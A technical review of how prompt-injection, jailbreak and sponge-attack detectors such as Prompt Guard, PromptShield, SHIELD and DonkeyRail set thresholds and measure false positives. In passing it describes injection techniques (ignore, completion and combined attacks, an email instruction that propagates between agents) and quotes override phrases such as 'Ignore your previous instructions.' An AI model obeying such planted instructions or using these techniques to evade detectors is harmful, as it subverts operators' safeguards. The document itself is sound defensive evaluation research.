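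The developers propose using a threshold of 0.03 only when a prompt contains phrases typical of DrAttack, such as "As a researcher" or "For educational purposes", and 0.25 otherwise. Most users would avoid the stricter 0.03 threshold, but students and researchers who use these phrases would not. An attacker who avoided the phrases would be subject to the 0.25 threshold, at which recall on DrAttack was zero. The developers acknowledge that legitimate prompts can have the same structure, but they don't report the FPR among legitimate prompts that contain the phrases, which is the rate that matters for this rule.

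### SHIELD's zero-false-positive threshold

*SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) defends against sponge attacks, which make a model produce extremely long outputs to exhaust computing resources. Its first stage is a nearest-neighbour detector that uses OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and begins with 15 stored prompts for each of four attack types. Prompts that pass go to a search for known attack strings and then to an LLM judge. Any stage can reject a prompt, so the system's false positive rate can't be lower than the first stage's.

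Sivaroopan and colleagues set the first threshold using 100 validation prompts, computing each prompt's highest similarity to a stored attack. They considered the threshold with the best F1 and a more cautious one with no false positives, and chose 0.6 to protect legitimate users. They call the result a strong guarantee for those users, but 100 prompts are too few to support that claim.

The paper doesn't report how many of the 100 prompts were benign. If 50 were, the upper 95% confidence bound on the false positive rate (FPR) would be nearly 6%. It would be 14% with only 20 benign prompts, and 3% even if all 100 were benign. The 0.6 threshold may leave some margin above the highest benign score, and the true FPR may be far lower than these bounds, but a sample of this size can't show that.

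A larger sample from the same sources wouldn't settle the question either, because the benign data come from benchmarks of mathematics, common sense, general knowledge, science and programming. A harder test would include legitimate requests for long reports with many parts, since one of the attacks, AutoDoS, takes the same form. Sivaroopan and colleagues report a similar false positive from an LLM filter they use for comparison, which flagged a harmless combinatorics problem because it asked for a detailed solution.

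The SHIELD paper sets the similarity threshold of 0.6 using only one type of attack, EOGen, although the first stage screens for all four. The reported F1 scores, from 95.3% to 100%, cover all three stages together, so they don't measure how many attacks the threshold catches. In one case study, a short malicious string inside a long harmless prompt got past the similarity check because the harmless text dominated the embedding. Once SHIELD had stored the string, the second stage could catch it by exact matching.

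SHIELD adds attacks to its library after failures. More stored attacks mean higher similarities for legitimate prompts too, so a threshold with no false positives at the start may produce some later. Sivaroopan and colleagues suggest that the growing library might eventually allow a lower threshold, with careful monitoring of false positives, but holding the false positive rate constant would require keeping the threshold where it is or raising it.

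*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) linked similar queries in a graph. It tested a range of similarity thresholds and chose 80% because that gave the highest F1. Thresholds of 90–95% left related attack queries unconnected, while 60–70% added noise. However, F1 is a weak basis for choosing a threshold when attacks are rare.

*Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) sets its threshold on one minus the cosine similarity and caps the false positive rate (FPR) at 3%. The average FPR was 2.93%. The automatic threshold procedure also has a target of flagging about half of all inputs. In ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare, that target would lower the threshold until the FPR reached the 3% cap.

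### Text overlap between agents

Similarity detectors can work without embeddings. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tests DonkeyRail, a guardrail against malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to the next. DonkeyRail compares an agent's reply with the emails the agent has retrieved, using three measures of shared wording (BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR). The assumption is that an agent passing on a planted instruction will copy much of its text. A logistic classifier combines the three measures into a score between 0 and 1.

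Xiao planted an email that asked an agent to add seven to a ticket number and to pass the instruction on. A reply counted as a successful attack if each of the next two agents then added seven to a new ticket number. This definition doesn't depend on wording, so a paraphrased instruction can also count. Xiao ran 72 attacks on each of two models, gpt-6-luna and gpt-6.1-sol, and separately collected legitimate replies to requests for an acknowledgment, a quotation, a paraphrase or the reuse of a template.

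The default threshold was 0.5. For each model, Xiao also set a threshold using only 192 legitimate replies, placing it just above the fourth-highest score so that at most three replies, or 1.6%, would trigger an alert. The table gives the results on 192 new legitimate replies per model, with different request templates and email formats.

| Agent model | Threshold | Successful attacks detected | Recall | Legitimate replies flagged | FPR |
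|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 0.5 | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 70 | 36.5% |
| Luna | Set on legitimate replies | 1 of 19 | 5.3% | 15 | 7.8% |
| Sol | 0.5 | None occurred | Undefined | 98 | 51.0% |
| Sol | Set on legitimate replies | None occurred | Undefined | 69 | 35.9% |

With the higher threshold, the detector missed nearly all the attacks on Luna that it had previously caught, and the FPR was still far above the intended limit. For Sol, the FPR was more than 20 times that limit. No attack on Sol succeeded, which is a good result for Sol under these conditions but leaves the detector's recall unknown.

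On the replies that Xiao used to set the thresholds, neither model produced any alerts, even though the rule allowed three. That can happen only if the four highest scores were equal, probably because several replies copied their source almost exactly. The replies also came from only 24 request templates, so they gave less information than 192 independent replies would have. Xiao changed both the templates and the email formats for the test, and can't tell which change caused the higher FPR. In an earlier experiment with the same templates in both sets, the threshold chosen using legitimate replies produced no false alarms but missed all 13 successful attacks.

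Nearly all the false alarms at a threshold of 0.5 came from legitimate copying. For Luna, the detector flagged 68 of 96 quotation and template replies, but only 2 of the 96 other replies. The overall FPR of 36.5% depends on Xiao's decision to make half the tasks copying tasks. If copying made up 5% of an operator's traffic, the same rates would give an FPR of about 5.5%. But the detector flagged every reply from either model that contained the complete requested text, so it would be unsuitable for an assistant whose job includes quoting emails.

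Xiao also found an error in DonkeyRail's published error rates. The software estimated the rates at a threshold of 0.5 by interpolating linearly between neighbouring thresholds on the ROC curve, instead of counting the flagged replies. For one simple version of the classifier, which gives only two different scores, the published FPR was 50.0%, but counting gives 23 of 1,500, or 1.5%. The mistake affected at least one error rate in each of the 21 published configurations, though for the three-measure classifier the FPR changed only from 2.2% to 1.9%.

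That classifier had an AUC of 0.998 on DonkeyRail's own test data, where the labels matched the presence of one fixed phrase. When Xiao compared successful attacks on Luna with legitimate replies, the AUC was 0.64 in the main experiment and 0.41 in the earlier one, where legitimate replies tended to score higher than successful attacks. The poor results in the earlier experiment therefore came from the score itself, not just the choice of threshold.

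## Prompt Guard measured in four evaluations

At an FPR of about 1%, published detection rates for Meta's Prompt Guard classifiers range from 0.9% to 97.5%. Differences between the models explain little of that range, since the model that detected 97.5% of attacks in one test detected only 1.2% in another at the same FPR.

### Two generations of the model

The original Prompt Guard, released in July 2024, classifies text as a jailbreak, an injection or benign. Its model card, Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M*, defines a jailbreak as text that explicitly tries to override the system prompt or the model's conditioning. An injection is text containing out-of-place instructions for a language model, such as a sentence on a web page telling it to recommend one product over all others. Meta advises developers to screen third-party text with both the jailbreak and injection labels, but users' messages with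 the jailbreak label alone, because users need freedom to give instructions.

Prompt Guard 2 has only two classes, benign and malicious, and comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Meta's model card for the larger one, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, defines malicious text as text that contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. Meta dropped the injection label because it found that objective "too broad to be useful". In its documentation page *Prompt Guard*, Meta now tells developers to migrate to the second generation.

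### What each evaluation tested

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reported Meta's own results for the original Prompt Guard. One test used real-world jailbreaks and benign prompts held out from training. The other used indirect injections from Meta's CyberSecEval benchmark, and its benign examples were similar texts without the injection.

Jacob and colleagues tested the original model on their PromptShield benchmark, which has two kinds of benign text. Conversational data are ordinary chat requests. Application-structured data combine a developer's prompt with the text it applies to, such as an instruction to summarise and the passage to be summarised. Only the second kind contains attacks, most of which use one of four techniques:

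- A naive attack adds a new task to the end of the text.
- An ignore attack does the same, but first tells the model to disregard its previous instructions.
- A completion attack supplies a plausible answer to the original task before giving the new one, so that the first task looks finished.
- A combined attack uses the fake answer and the instruction to disregard.

The other two evaluations tested Prompt Guard 2. *PIDS-Bench* has a general test set and several stress sets, including one of hard-benign prompts. Lan and colleagues pooled four existing collections. Most of the attacks in the pooled set come from BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions planted in external content.

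| Model | Evaluation | Attacks in the data | Label counted as a detection | Threshold | Share of attacks | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Wan and colleagues | Real-world jailbreaks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 97.5% | 3.9% |
| Original | Wan and colleagues | Indirect injections | Not stated | Not stated | About half | 71.4% | 1.0% |
| Original | Jacob and colleagues | Any injected task | Jailbreak | 0.5 | Not stated | 22.8% | 2.9% |
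| Original | Jacob and colleagues | Any injected task | Jailbreak | 0.99988 | Not stated | 12.8% | 1.0% |
| Original | Jacob and colleagues | Any injected task | Jailbreak | Set for 0.1% FPR | Not stated | 9.4% | 0.1% |
| 2, 86M | *PIDS-Bench*, test set | Six types of injection | Malicious | 0.5 | 53% | 36.9% | 0.05% (implied) |
| 2, 86M | *PIDS-Bench*, hard-benign set | None | Malicious | 0.5 | 0% | Undefined | 15.2% |
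| 2, 86M | Lan and colleagues | Mostly indirect injections | Malicious | 0.5 | 88.2% | 6.8% | 10.0% |
| 2, 86M | Lan and colleagues | Mostly indirect injections | Malicious | Set for 1% FPR | 88.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 2, 22M | Lan and colleagues | Mostly indirect injections | Malicious | 0.5 | 88.2% | 9.2% | 14.3% |
| 2, 22M | Lan and colleagues | Mostly indirect injections | Malicious | Set for 1% FPR | 88.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

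The share of attacks in a test set doesn't affect the TPR or FPR, so it can't explain any of these gaps. A high share does raise the area under the precision-recall curve, which is why the 86M model reaches 0.920 in Lan and colleagues' test, where random scores would get 0.882.

Meta's card for Prompt Guard 2 adds results from a private jailbreak benchmark. At an FPR of 1%, the original model detected 21.2% of attacks, while the new 86M model detected 97.5% and the 22M model 88.7%. The original model's detection rate at 1% FPR is 71.4%, 21.2% or 12.8%, depending on the test, and two of those three figures come from Meta.

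### Different attacks

The kind of attack probably explains most of the gap between 97.5% and 1.2% for the 86M model. Of Lan and colleagues' 41,981 attacks, 36,075 (86%) come from BIPIA, and the model missed nearly all of these. Lan and colleagues don't give the model's recall for each collection, but they report a Brier score (the mean squared error of its probabilities) of 0.979 on BIPIA. At a threshold of 0.5, a correctly classified input has a squared error of at most 0.25 and a misclassified one at most 1, so the model can have classified at most about 3% of the BIPIA inputs correctly.

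Prompt Guard caught 2,862 attacks in total, so it must have caught at least 30% of those from collections other than BIPIA. That is consistent with the 36.9% in *PIDS-Bench*. The 93% miss rate is therefore mostly due to the BIPIA attacks, and it would have been much lower in a pool with fewer of them.

An instruction planted in an email or web page can request an action without mentioning earlier instructions. Such a request falls outside Meta's definition of malicious text, so many of the misses may be inputs that Prompt Guard 2 was never meant to flag. That is a fair defence of the classifier, but an operator whose assistant reads email still needs to catch them. Input length may also explain some of the misses. Both generations process at most 512 tokens at a time, and Meta recommends splitting longer inputs into segments. Lan and colleagues don't mention doing so, and without splitting,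 an injection near the end of a long document never reaches the model.

The same mismatch affects the other two evaluations. In PromptShield, two of the four techniques, naive and completion attacks, contain no explicit override. If the four are equally common, half of the attacks built from them don't fit Meta's description of a jailbreak. In *PIDS-Bench*, only 29% of the injections are direct overrides. The rest use role-play, false context, encoded text and other methods.

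Recall at a single threshold can vary just as much between two collections. *Prompt Guard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's guardrail documentation, gives results for Prompt Guard 2 at its native decision rule. Recall was 97.3% on attacks from Gandalf, a game in which players try to extract a password. On another collection, deepset, F1 was 0.235, which corresponds to a recall of 13% if there were no false positives.

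Recall also counts attacks that would have failed even if the detector had missed them. When Jacob and colleagues tried 200 injections from their benchmark on four language models, between 43% and 59% succeeded, depending on the model.

### Different benign text

*PIDS-Bench* reports that Prompt Guard 2 catches 36.9% of attacks in the general test set and has an FPR of 15.2% on the hard-benign set, which has no attacks. Because these figures come from different data, they can't be combined into one operating point.

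The FPR on the general test set can be calculated from the published recall of 0.369 and F1 of 0.539. These fit only one set of counts, in which the model caught 764 of 2,070 attacks and flagged 1 of 1,848 benign prompts. The FPR was therefore about 0.05% (Wilson interval 0.01% to 0.3%). At the same threshold, the model flagged 223 of 1,472 prompts in the hard-benign set, a rate about 280 times as high.

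If one request in a thousand is an attack and recall is 36.9%, precision is about 41% at the lower FPR and 0.2% at the higher one. Precision might be near 41% for a general chat service, but could be much closer to 0.2% for a help desk for security engineers.

Nearly all the benign inputs in Lan and colleagues' pool (5,488 of 5,630) come from *PIDS-Bench*, which includes sets designed to provoke false alarms. At a threshold of 0.5, the 86M model flagged a larger share of the benign inputs than of the attacks. Its AUC was still 0.757, because most low-scoring attacks still scored slightly above most benign inputs. But many of the highest-scoring inputs are benign prompts that resemble attacks, and at an FPR of 1% the model flags only the highest-scoring inputs. Random scores would catch 1% of attacks at that FPR, so the 86M model's 1.2% is hardly better than chance and the 22M model's 0.9%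 is slightly worse.

Lan and colleagues conclude that none of the detectors they tested supports automatic blocking at a low FPR on this mixture, and their results justify that conclusion. But the results don't show that Prompt Guard 2 catches only 1% of attacks in ordinary traffic at an FPR of 1%. Lan and colleagues also warn against treating the pooled results as a universal ranking of the models.

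### The choice of label

With the original Prompt Guard, the tester also has to decide which output counts as a detection. Jacob and colleagues found that the model gave the injection label to harmless text such as "hello!". When they asked the model's developers, they were told that the jailbreak label was closer to what the *PromptShield* paper means by an injection. They used the jailbreak label for all their results.

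This was a reasonable choice for their benchmark. The detectors receive the developer's prompt and the untrusted text joined together, so even a harmless input contains instructions to a language model, which the injection label is supposed to find. But Meta recommends that label for third-party text on its own, which shouldn't contain instructions. An operator who screened only retrieved documents, using both labels, would be running a different detector from the one Jacob and colleagues measured.

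They describe their 12.8% as far worse than the 71% that Meta reported at the same FPR. Wan and colleagues don't state which label produced the 71.4%, but they describe the test as one of detecting injections, so it was presumably the injection label or both. If so, the two evaluations measured different outputs and also used different attacks, benign text and forms of input. The two figures don't show how much each difference contributes to the gap. Running both labels on both data sets would isolate the effect of the label.

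Prompt Guard 2 has a single malicious label, so this problem doesn't arise there.

### Where the threshold lies

The threshold explains differences within one data set, but not the large gaps between data sets. On PromptShield, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99988 cut the original model's FPR from 2.9% to 1.0% and its TPR from 22.8% to 12.8%. Even the results at 0.5 are far from the 71.4% that Wan and colleagues reported.

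The scores cluster so tightly near the top of the range that the FPR was still 1.8% at a threshold of 0.999. Meta's example of an attack, "Ignore your previous instructions.", scores 0.999945, just above the threshold that brings the FPR to 1%. An operator whose software rounds scores to three decimals couldn't set that threshold.

Which of two detectors looks better can also depend on the FPR. In Jacob and colleagues' results, Prompt Guard has a higher AUC than InjecGuard, a competing classifier (0.874 against 0.765), but the order at low FPRs changes twice:

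| FPR | Prompt Guard (original) | InjecGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.8% | 20.4% |
| 0.5% | 12.4% | 16.3% |
| 0.1% | 9.4% | 6.6% |
| 0.05% | 1.5% | 4.3% |

Each model outperforms the other in at least one row, so either vendor could pick a row that favors its own product. The figures at the two lowest FPRs are based on few false positives, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

*PIDS-Bench* reports results for Prompt Guard 2 only at a threshold of 0.5. It excludes the model from its threshold sweep on the grounds that the model provides no continuous score. This is incorrect, since Meta's model card includes code that returns the model's logits, and Lan and colleagues computed a full set of operating points from its probabilities. A sweep on the *PIDS-Bench* test set would have been particularly useful because the model's FPR there is only 0.05% at 0.5, which leaves plenty of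 room to lower the threshold and catch more attacks.

### PromptShield's own detector

Jacob and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on their benchmark as a detector. It had an AUC of 0.998 and caught 94.8% of attacks at an FPR of 1%, 65.3% at 0.1% and 47.5% at 0.05%. The original Prompt Guard caught 9.4% at an FPR of 0.1%.

They set the thresholds for all detectors on the evaluation data and write that they should have used the validation data. The error matters little here because the evaluation set has about 24,000 prompts. If half of them are benign, an FPR of 0.1% allows 12 false positives, and the expected FPR on new prompts from the same source is 13/12,001, or 0.108%. Ordinary sampling error is larger, with a Wilson interval of 0.06% to 0.17%. The procedure also accepted any threshold whose FPR was within 25% of the target.

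A more serious problem is that the 65.3%, like Meta's figures, was measured on one collection of attacks and benign text. Jacob and colleagues drew their training and test data from different sources, and introduced the injected task with ten phrases in training and eleven others in testing. But both halves of the benchmark use the same four attack techniques, so the result shows that the detector can handle new wording and new tasks, and gives much less reason to expect it to detect a new technique. They left out attacks found by automated search, such as GCG, because of their expense, and didn't test attackers who adapt to the detector.

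The comparison favors PromptShield because, unlike Prompt Guard, it was trained on data similar to the test data. A version of PromptShield based on the much smaller DeBERTa still caught 31.5% of attacks at an FPR of 0.1%, over three times Prompt Guard's rate, so model size doesn't fully explain PromptShield's lead. Jacob and colleagues credit the quality of their training data, but its similarity to the test data is an equally good explanation. Only a test on someone else's benchmark could separate the two.

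The FPR depends on the benign text here as well. With a threshold set for an FPR of 0.1% on application-structured data, the detector flagged 0.18% of conversational data. If nearly all legitimate traffic were chat and one request in a thousand were an attack, precision would be about 27%, rather than the 40% that an FPR of 0.1% would give. The FPR on real chat could be even higher. Jacob and colleagues used a strict filter to remove toxic and harmful conversations from one of their chat collections, so that jailbreaks wouldn't be confused with injections. As a result, the benchmark hardly measures how often the detector wrongly flags toxic requests that contain no injection, and a model provider would receive many of these.

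The results at the lowest FPRs are noisy. A version trained on 5,000 prompts caught 50.7% of attacks at an FPR of 0.05%, more than the version trained on 20,000. Jacob and colleagues also found that performance at very low FPRs varied with how they split the data into training and validation sets, though their detector always beat the existing ones.

The 65.3% is therefore open to much the same objection as Meta's figures, although it has better support. Jacob and colleagues report four FPRs and published their benchmark and code, so anyone can repeat the test or run the detector on other data.

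### When a single operating point is informative

*PIDS-Bench* tests ready-made detectors at their default thresholds because the results then describe the products as most customers will run them. The same argument can be made for reporting only one operating point.

That defence holds only if a customer can reproduce the configuration. Wan and colleagues attribute their results to "our selected threshold" but never give the number. Their ROC curves show the trade-off but not the threshold that produces each point. They also advise developers to fine-tune the original Prompt Guard on their own application's prompts before using it, which is not the configuration they measured.

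Reports of recall also need to name the data used. Groq hosts the model, and its customer page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, lists "97.5% recall at 1% false positive rate" without naming the benchmark. This is Meta's result for English jailbreaks on private data. The original Prompt Guard's recall on jailbreaks in 2024 was also 97.5%, at an FPR of 3.9%, so a reader who sees only the recall can't tell which generation it belongs to.

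Clarifai, another company that hosts models, gives more useful results for the original Prompt Guard because it lists five test sets side by side. A customer with multilingual users, for example, can easily find the relevant figures. The model caught 99.9% of jailbreaks like those in its training data, with an FPR of 0.4%. The FPR was 3.9% on unfamiliar jailbreaks and 5.3% on jailbreaks in several languages, where recall was 91.5%.

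A vendor that reports only one threshold can still give results for several kinds of text, with the label and the counts. For the 86M model at 0.5, the vendor would state that it caught 764 of 2,070 attacks and flagged 1 of 1,848 ordinary prompts and 223 of 1,472 hard-benign ones. An operator could then estimate the FPR for their own traffic. If 2% of legitimate prompts were hard-benign, the FPR would be about 0.36%.

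## A full sweep that found no acceptable threshold

In *PIDS-Bench*, Yusuf Khalid Shire and Sang-Chul Kim tested whether raising the threshold could fix detectors that flag too many legitimate prompts. They trained three prompt-injection detectors, tried thresholds from 0 to 1, and found none at which any of the three caught enough attacks without blocking too many hard-benign prompts.

### Earlier hard-benign tests

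A detector that reacts to suspicious words can look excellent if its test contains only attacks and ordinary text. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes this problem for email assistants. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test set called NotInject to expose it. They looked for words that are much more common in attacks than in benign text, such as "ignore", and removed unsuitable ones with the help of a language model and three human reviewers. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 339 harmless prompts, each containing one, two or three of the remaining words.

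NotInject contains no attacks, so accuracy on it is one minus the FPR. Four open-source detectors had an accuracy below 60%, which means they flagged more than 40% of the prompts. Li and Liu call this close to random guessing, but the comparison means little here because a detector can reach 100% by never flagging anything.

Some newer models do much better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false positives on NotInject for two safety classifiers, LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma, and five each for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard. A fifth classifier, Granite, had a false positive rate (FPR) of 1.8% with one trigger word and 10.6% with three. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), every model with at least 4 billion parameters passed all 50 hard-benign prompts, although by the 3/n rule the true FPR could still be as high as 6%. XSTest is a similar test for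 harmful-content filters and includes questions about "killing" a computer process. A filter in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) had an FPR of 4.8% on it.

A language model wrote all of NotInject's prompts for the test. Shire and Kim also used some purpose-written prompts, but took most of their hard-benign set from public collections, including real chatbot conversations.

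### The benchmark and the detectors

The main part of *PIDS-Bench* has 35,000 prompts, divided into 27,093 for training, 3,989 for validation and 3,918 for testing. Slightly more than half are attacks. Shire and Kim kept every paraphrase and disguised version of a prompt in the same set as the original.

The 1,472 hard-benign prompts form a separate set with no attacks. Of these, 872 come from three public collections: 664 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 140 from OpenAssistant and 68 from Dolly. Shire and Kim selected these 872 by topic, such as security or system prompts, not by whether a detector had flagged them. The other 600 were written for the benchmark in eight groups of 75, including security education, guardrail design and role-play.

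Attacks mislabelled as benign would inflate the FPR on such a set. The first author reviewed a sample of 200 prompts and judged three not clearly benign. A second annotator, who had not seen those labels, disagreed about one prompt. Shire and Kim use that disagreement to put the label error rate at 0.5%. Counting the three doubtful prompts instead gives an estimate of 1.5%, with a Wilson interval of 0.5% to 4.3%. Both rates are far too low to explain FPRs above 30%.

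The simplest of the three detectors is a logistic regression on word frequencies. The other two are DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3, language models that Shire and Kim fine-tuned as classifiers. They trained each detector five times on the same data with different random seeds, though the logistic regression was identical each time. For each run, they tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002 and selected the one with the highest F1 on the validation set.

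### What the sweep found

Shire and Kim looked for a threshold that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 on the test set and an FPR of at most 10% on the public-corpus prompts. The table gives averages over the five runs.

| Detector | Selected thresholds | F1 at those thresholds | FPR on public-corpus prompts at those thresholds | Lowest FPR with F1 of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.518 | 0.967 | 45.1% | 24.1% |
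| DistilBERT | 0.112 to 0.664 | 0.983 | 47.1% | 27.7% |
| DeBERTa | 0.010 to 0.904 | 0.988 | 32.8% | 22.6% |

The figures in the last column overstate the detectors' performance, because finding them requires the labels of both test sets. Even so, no run got its FPR down to 10%. The best run, which used DistilBERT, wrongly flagged about 107 of the 872 prompts (12.3%), while the limit allows 87. DeBERTa's lowest FPR ranged from 15.0% to 31.1% across runs.

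The same detectors do very well on ordinary text. At an FPR of 1% on the benign test prompts, DeBERTa caught 98.4% of attacks and DistilBERT 96.3%. Testing only on that data would give no reason to suspect a problem.

### Scores crowded at the top

In the one DeBERTa run for which Shire and Kim describe the scores, 62.8% of hard-benign prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32.1% scored 0.9 or more. The remaining 5.1%, about 75 prompts, scored in between. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would therefore reduce the FPR on this set only from about 37% to 32%.

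Whether a threshold can separate attacks from hard-benign prompts depends on how much their scores overlap, which only the sweep can test. Shire and Kim conclude that no threshold can recover the high-scoring prompts because they score so far above 0.5, but that distance alone doesn't rule out a workable threshold. If most attacks scored 0.9999 and most hard-benign prompts 0.99, a threshold of 0.999 would separate them.

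The sweep has a gap in this region. Its last two thresholds are 0.998 and 1, so it can't separate scores with logits above 6.2. Fine-tuned classifiers often produce such scores. For example, the original Prompt Guard needed a threshold of 0.99988 to reach a 1% FPR on PromptShield. The bottom of the range has the same problem. Shire and Kim's selection rule gave a threshold of 0.002 for a ready-made detector from the security company ProtectAI. That was the lowest threshold above zero in the sweep, and an even lower one might have had a better F1.

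Another experiment raises doubts about the grid. Shire and Kim used the hard-benign labels to choose thresholds, which no operator could do in practice, and required only that the detector catch at least half of the attacks. They counted false positives on all 1,472 hard-benign prompts. DistilBERT could meet FPR limits of both 10% and 5%, with a recall of 78.9%. If that is the highest recall possible under both limits, one threshold step lowered the FPR from above 10% to 5% or less, and a finer grid would have found points in between.

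The results for DeBERTa contradict each other. The paper gives 15.5% as the lowest FPR at which DeBERTa catches half of the attacks, but also says that DeBERTa can just meet the 10% limit, with a recall of 92.2%. With few false positives on the test set, that recall gives an F1 of about 0.96. DeBERTa would then meet both targets on the full hard-benign set, but the paper reports that no point in the sweep does.

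So the sweep supports the slightly narrower claim that no threshold *on the grid* met both targets. A finer sweep might well confirm the result, because the lowest average FPRs are more than twice the limit. It would be easy to run, since Shire and Kim have published their code and most of their data.

### An unstable threshold with stable performance

The five DeBERTa runs selected thresholds of 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904, but the F1 scores at those thresholds had a standard deviation of only 0.0008.

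On the validation set, nearly all attacks score close to 1 and nearly all benign prompts close to 0, so thresholds of 0.01 and 0.904 flag almost the same prompts. F1 is nearly flat between them, and the location of its peak depends on a handful of prompts. One extra false positive lowers F1 by roughly 0.0002. A different random seed changes a few scores slightly, which can move the peak to the other end of the range.

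A developer can therefore check the stability of the threshold and of performance separately, by comparing the thresholds selected in repeated runs and then the TPR and FPR at those thresholds. Across the DeBERTa runs, the public-corpus FPR had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points at the selected thresholds and 5.3 points with the threshold fixed at 0.5, so most of the variation comes from training rather than the choice of threshold.

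Performance can also be unstable at a fixed threshold. On legal documents, DistilBERT had an average FPR of 25.4% at a threshold of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 19.8 points across runs.

Like JailGuard's stable accuracy, though, a flat F1 curve can hide differences that matter to an operator. Suppose the FPR on the benign test prompts doubles from 0.7% to 1.4% while the TPR stays at 98.75%. F1 drops by only 0.003, but if one request in a thousand is an attack, precision falls from 12.4% to 6.6%. An operator who wants fewer false alarms could pick a higher threshold on the flat part of the curve with little loss in F1. The average of the five selected thresholds, 0.324, has no particular merit, since it wasn't selected in any run.

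### Why temperature scaling can't help

A detector that gives a harmless prompt a score of 0.99 is plainly overconfident, so recalibrating its probabilities might seem to be the answer. In symbols, temperature scaling replaces the score σ(z) with

q = σ(z/T), where T > 0

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues fitted T on validation data by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Fitting this single number calibrated image classifiers better than several more flexible methods.

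With T = 2, a logit of 4 becomes 2, and the score falls from 0.982 to 0.881. A logit of −4 becomes −2, and the score rises from 0.018 to 0.119. For any threshold τ, the scaled score reaches the threshold when

z ≥ T × ln(τ/(1 − τ))

At τ = 0.5 the logarithm is zero, so the condition is z ≥ 0 for any T. At other thresholds, scaling changes the z needed to meet a given τ. For DeBERTa, Shire and Kim found an average T of 2.02, so a threshold of 0.9 after scaling corresponds to 0.988 before scaling.

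Scaling cut DeBERTa's expected calibration error on ordinary data from 0.0114 to 0.0052. Its FPR on the full hard-benign set at a threshold of 0.5 stayed at 38.25%, as the formula guarantees. The good calibration doesn't carry over to that set, where even the prompts that score 0.9 or more are all meant to be benign.

Platt scaling computes σ(az + b), and the constant b can move prompts across 0.5. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes a classifier's predicted class. But if a is positive, Platt scaling keeps the prompts in the same order, so its decisions at 0.5 match those at some other threshold on the original scale. Neither Platt scaling nor temperature scaling can reach an operating point that an exact sweep would miss.

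As a side effect, temperature scaling could have let the sweep test operating points that the original coarse grid skipped. The grid has no thresholds between 0.998 and 1, but scaling with T = 2.02 spreads the scores in that range over 0.956 to 1, which contains 22 thresholds.

### Retraining on hard-benign prompts

If the threshold can't fix the problem, better training data might. Shire and Kim added 419 hard-benign prompts to the training set, none of which appear in the test data, and trained DeBERTa and DistilBERT again with the same five seeds. At a threshold of 0.5, the FPR changed as follows:

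| Detector | Written prompts, before | Written prompts, after | Public-corpus prompts, before | Public-corpus prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% | 0.1% | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% | 1.2% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The effect on the written prompts is very large. DeBERTa's mean and standard deviation are consistent with three false positives among the 600 prompts in one run and none in the other four. On the public-corpus prompts, DeBERTa's FPR barely changed, and DistilBERT's seven-point drop is within the variation between runs (p = 0.13). F1 on the test set did not change.

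Adding the extra training prompts almost completely solved DeBERTa's false-positive problem on similar prompts, but not at all on the others. The combined hard-benign FPR, which fell from 38.3% to 18.4%, obscures this difference. Using 100, 200 or 300 extra prompts instead of 419 made no consistent difference to the public-corpus rate. Shire and Kim didn't try adding public-corpus prompts to the training data, which is the obvious next experiment.

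This result also casts doubt on an earlier remedy. Li and Liu ran their detector on each token in its vocabulary separately and recorded which ones it classified as attacks. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless prompts containing those tokens, and retrained the detector with them. They did not train on NotInject, but the same model wrote both sets of prompts, apparently from the same instructions. InjecGuard may therefore have done well on NotInject partly because the prompts resembled its training data, as the retrained DeBERTa did on the written prompts.

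### What the detectors react to

Shire and Kim suspect that their detectors rely on words and phrasing that are common in attacks but also occur in harmless text. The logistic regression provides the most direct evidence because its weights are readable. Words such as "disregard", "system" and "instructions" strongly raise its attack score. A harmless request for help writing a system prompt that *resists* hijacking scored 0.850.

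A plain keyword filter behaves similarly. It caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the test set and flagged no benign test prompts, but it flagged 22.9% of the hard-benign set. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports similar behavior in experiments on other models, where inserting a single word typical of attacks raised refusals of harmless text by 40–50%, while comparable neutral words had no such effect.

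The FPR also depends on phrasing. Shire and Kim marked the public-corpus prompts that contained constructions such as "act as a" or "imagine you are". DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the marked prompts and 24.7% of the rest. The source corpus had a smaller effect of its own, with an FPR of 37.0% for LMSYS, 18.3% for OpenAssistant and 4.7% for Dolly.

The way Shire and Kim prepared their data may have caused that source effect. They used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase every benign prompt they took from a public collection for the main corpus, but the LMSYS prompts in the hard-benign set are in the users' own words. The main corpus has hardly any unedited chat messages labelled as benign, so a detector trained on it might associate rough or unusual writing with attacks. Running the detectors on unedited LMSYS prompts about cooking or travel would test this.

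There is some evidence against that explanation. DistilBERT had FPRs between 0.2% and 2.9% on medical, financial and programming text from outside collections, which it had also never seen. But those texts are edited documents, question-and-answer pairs and code, which have little in common with chat messages.

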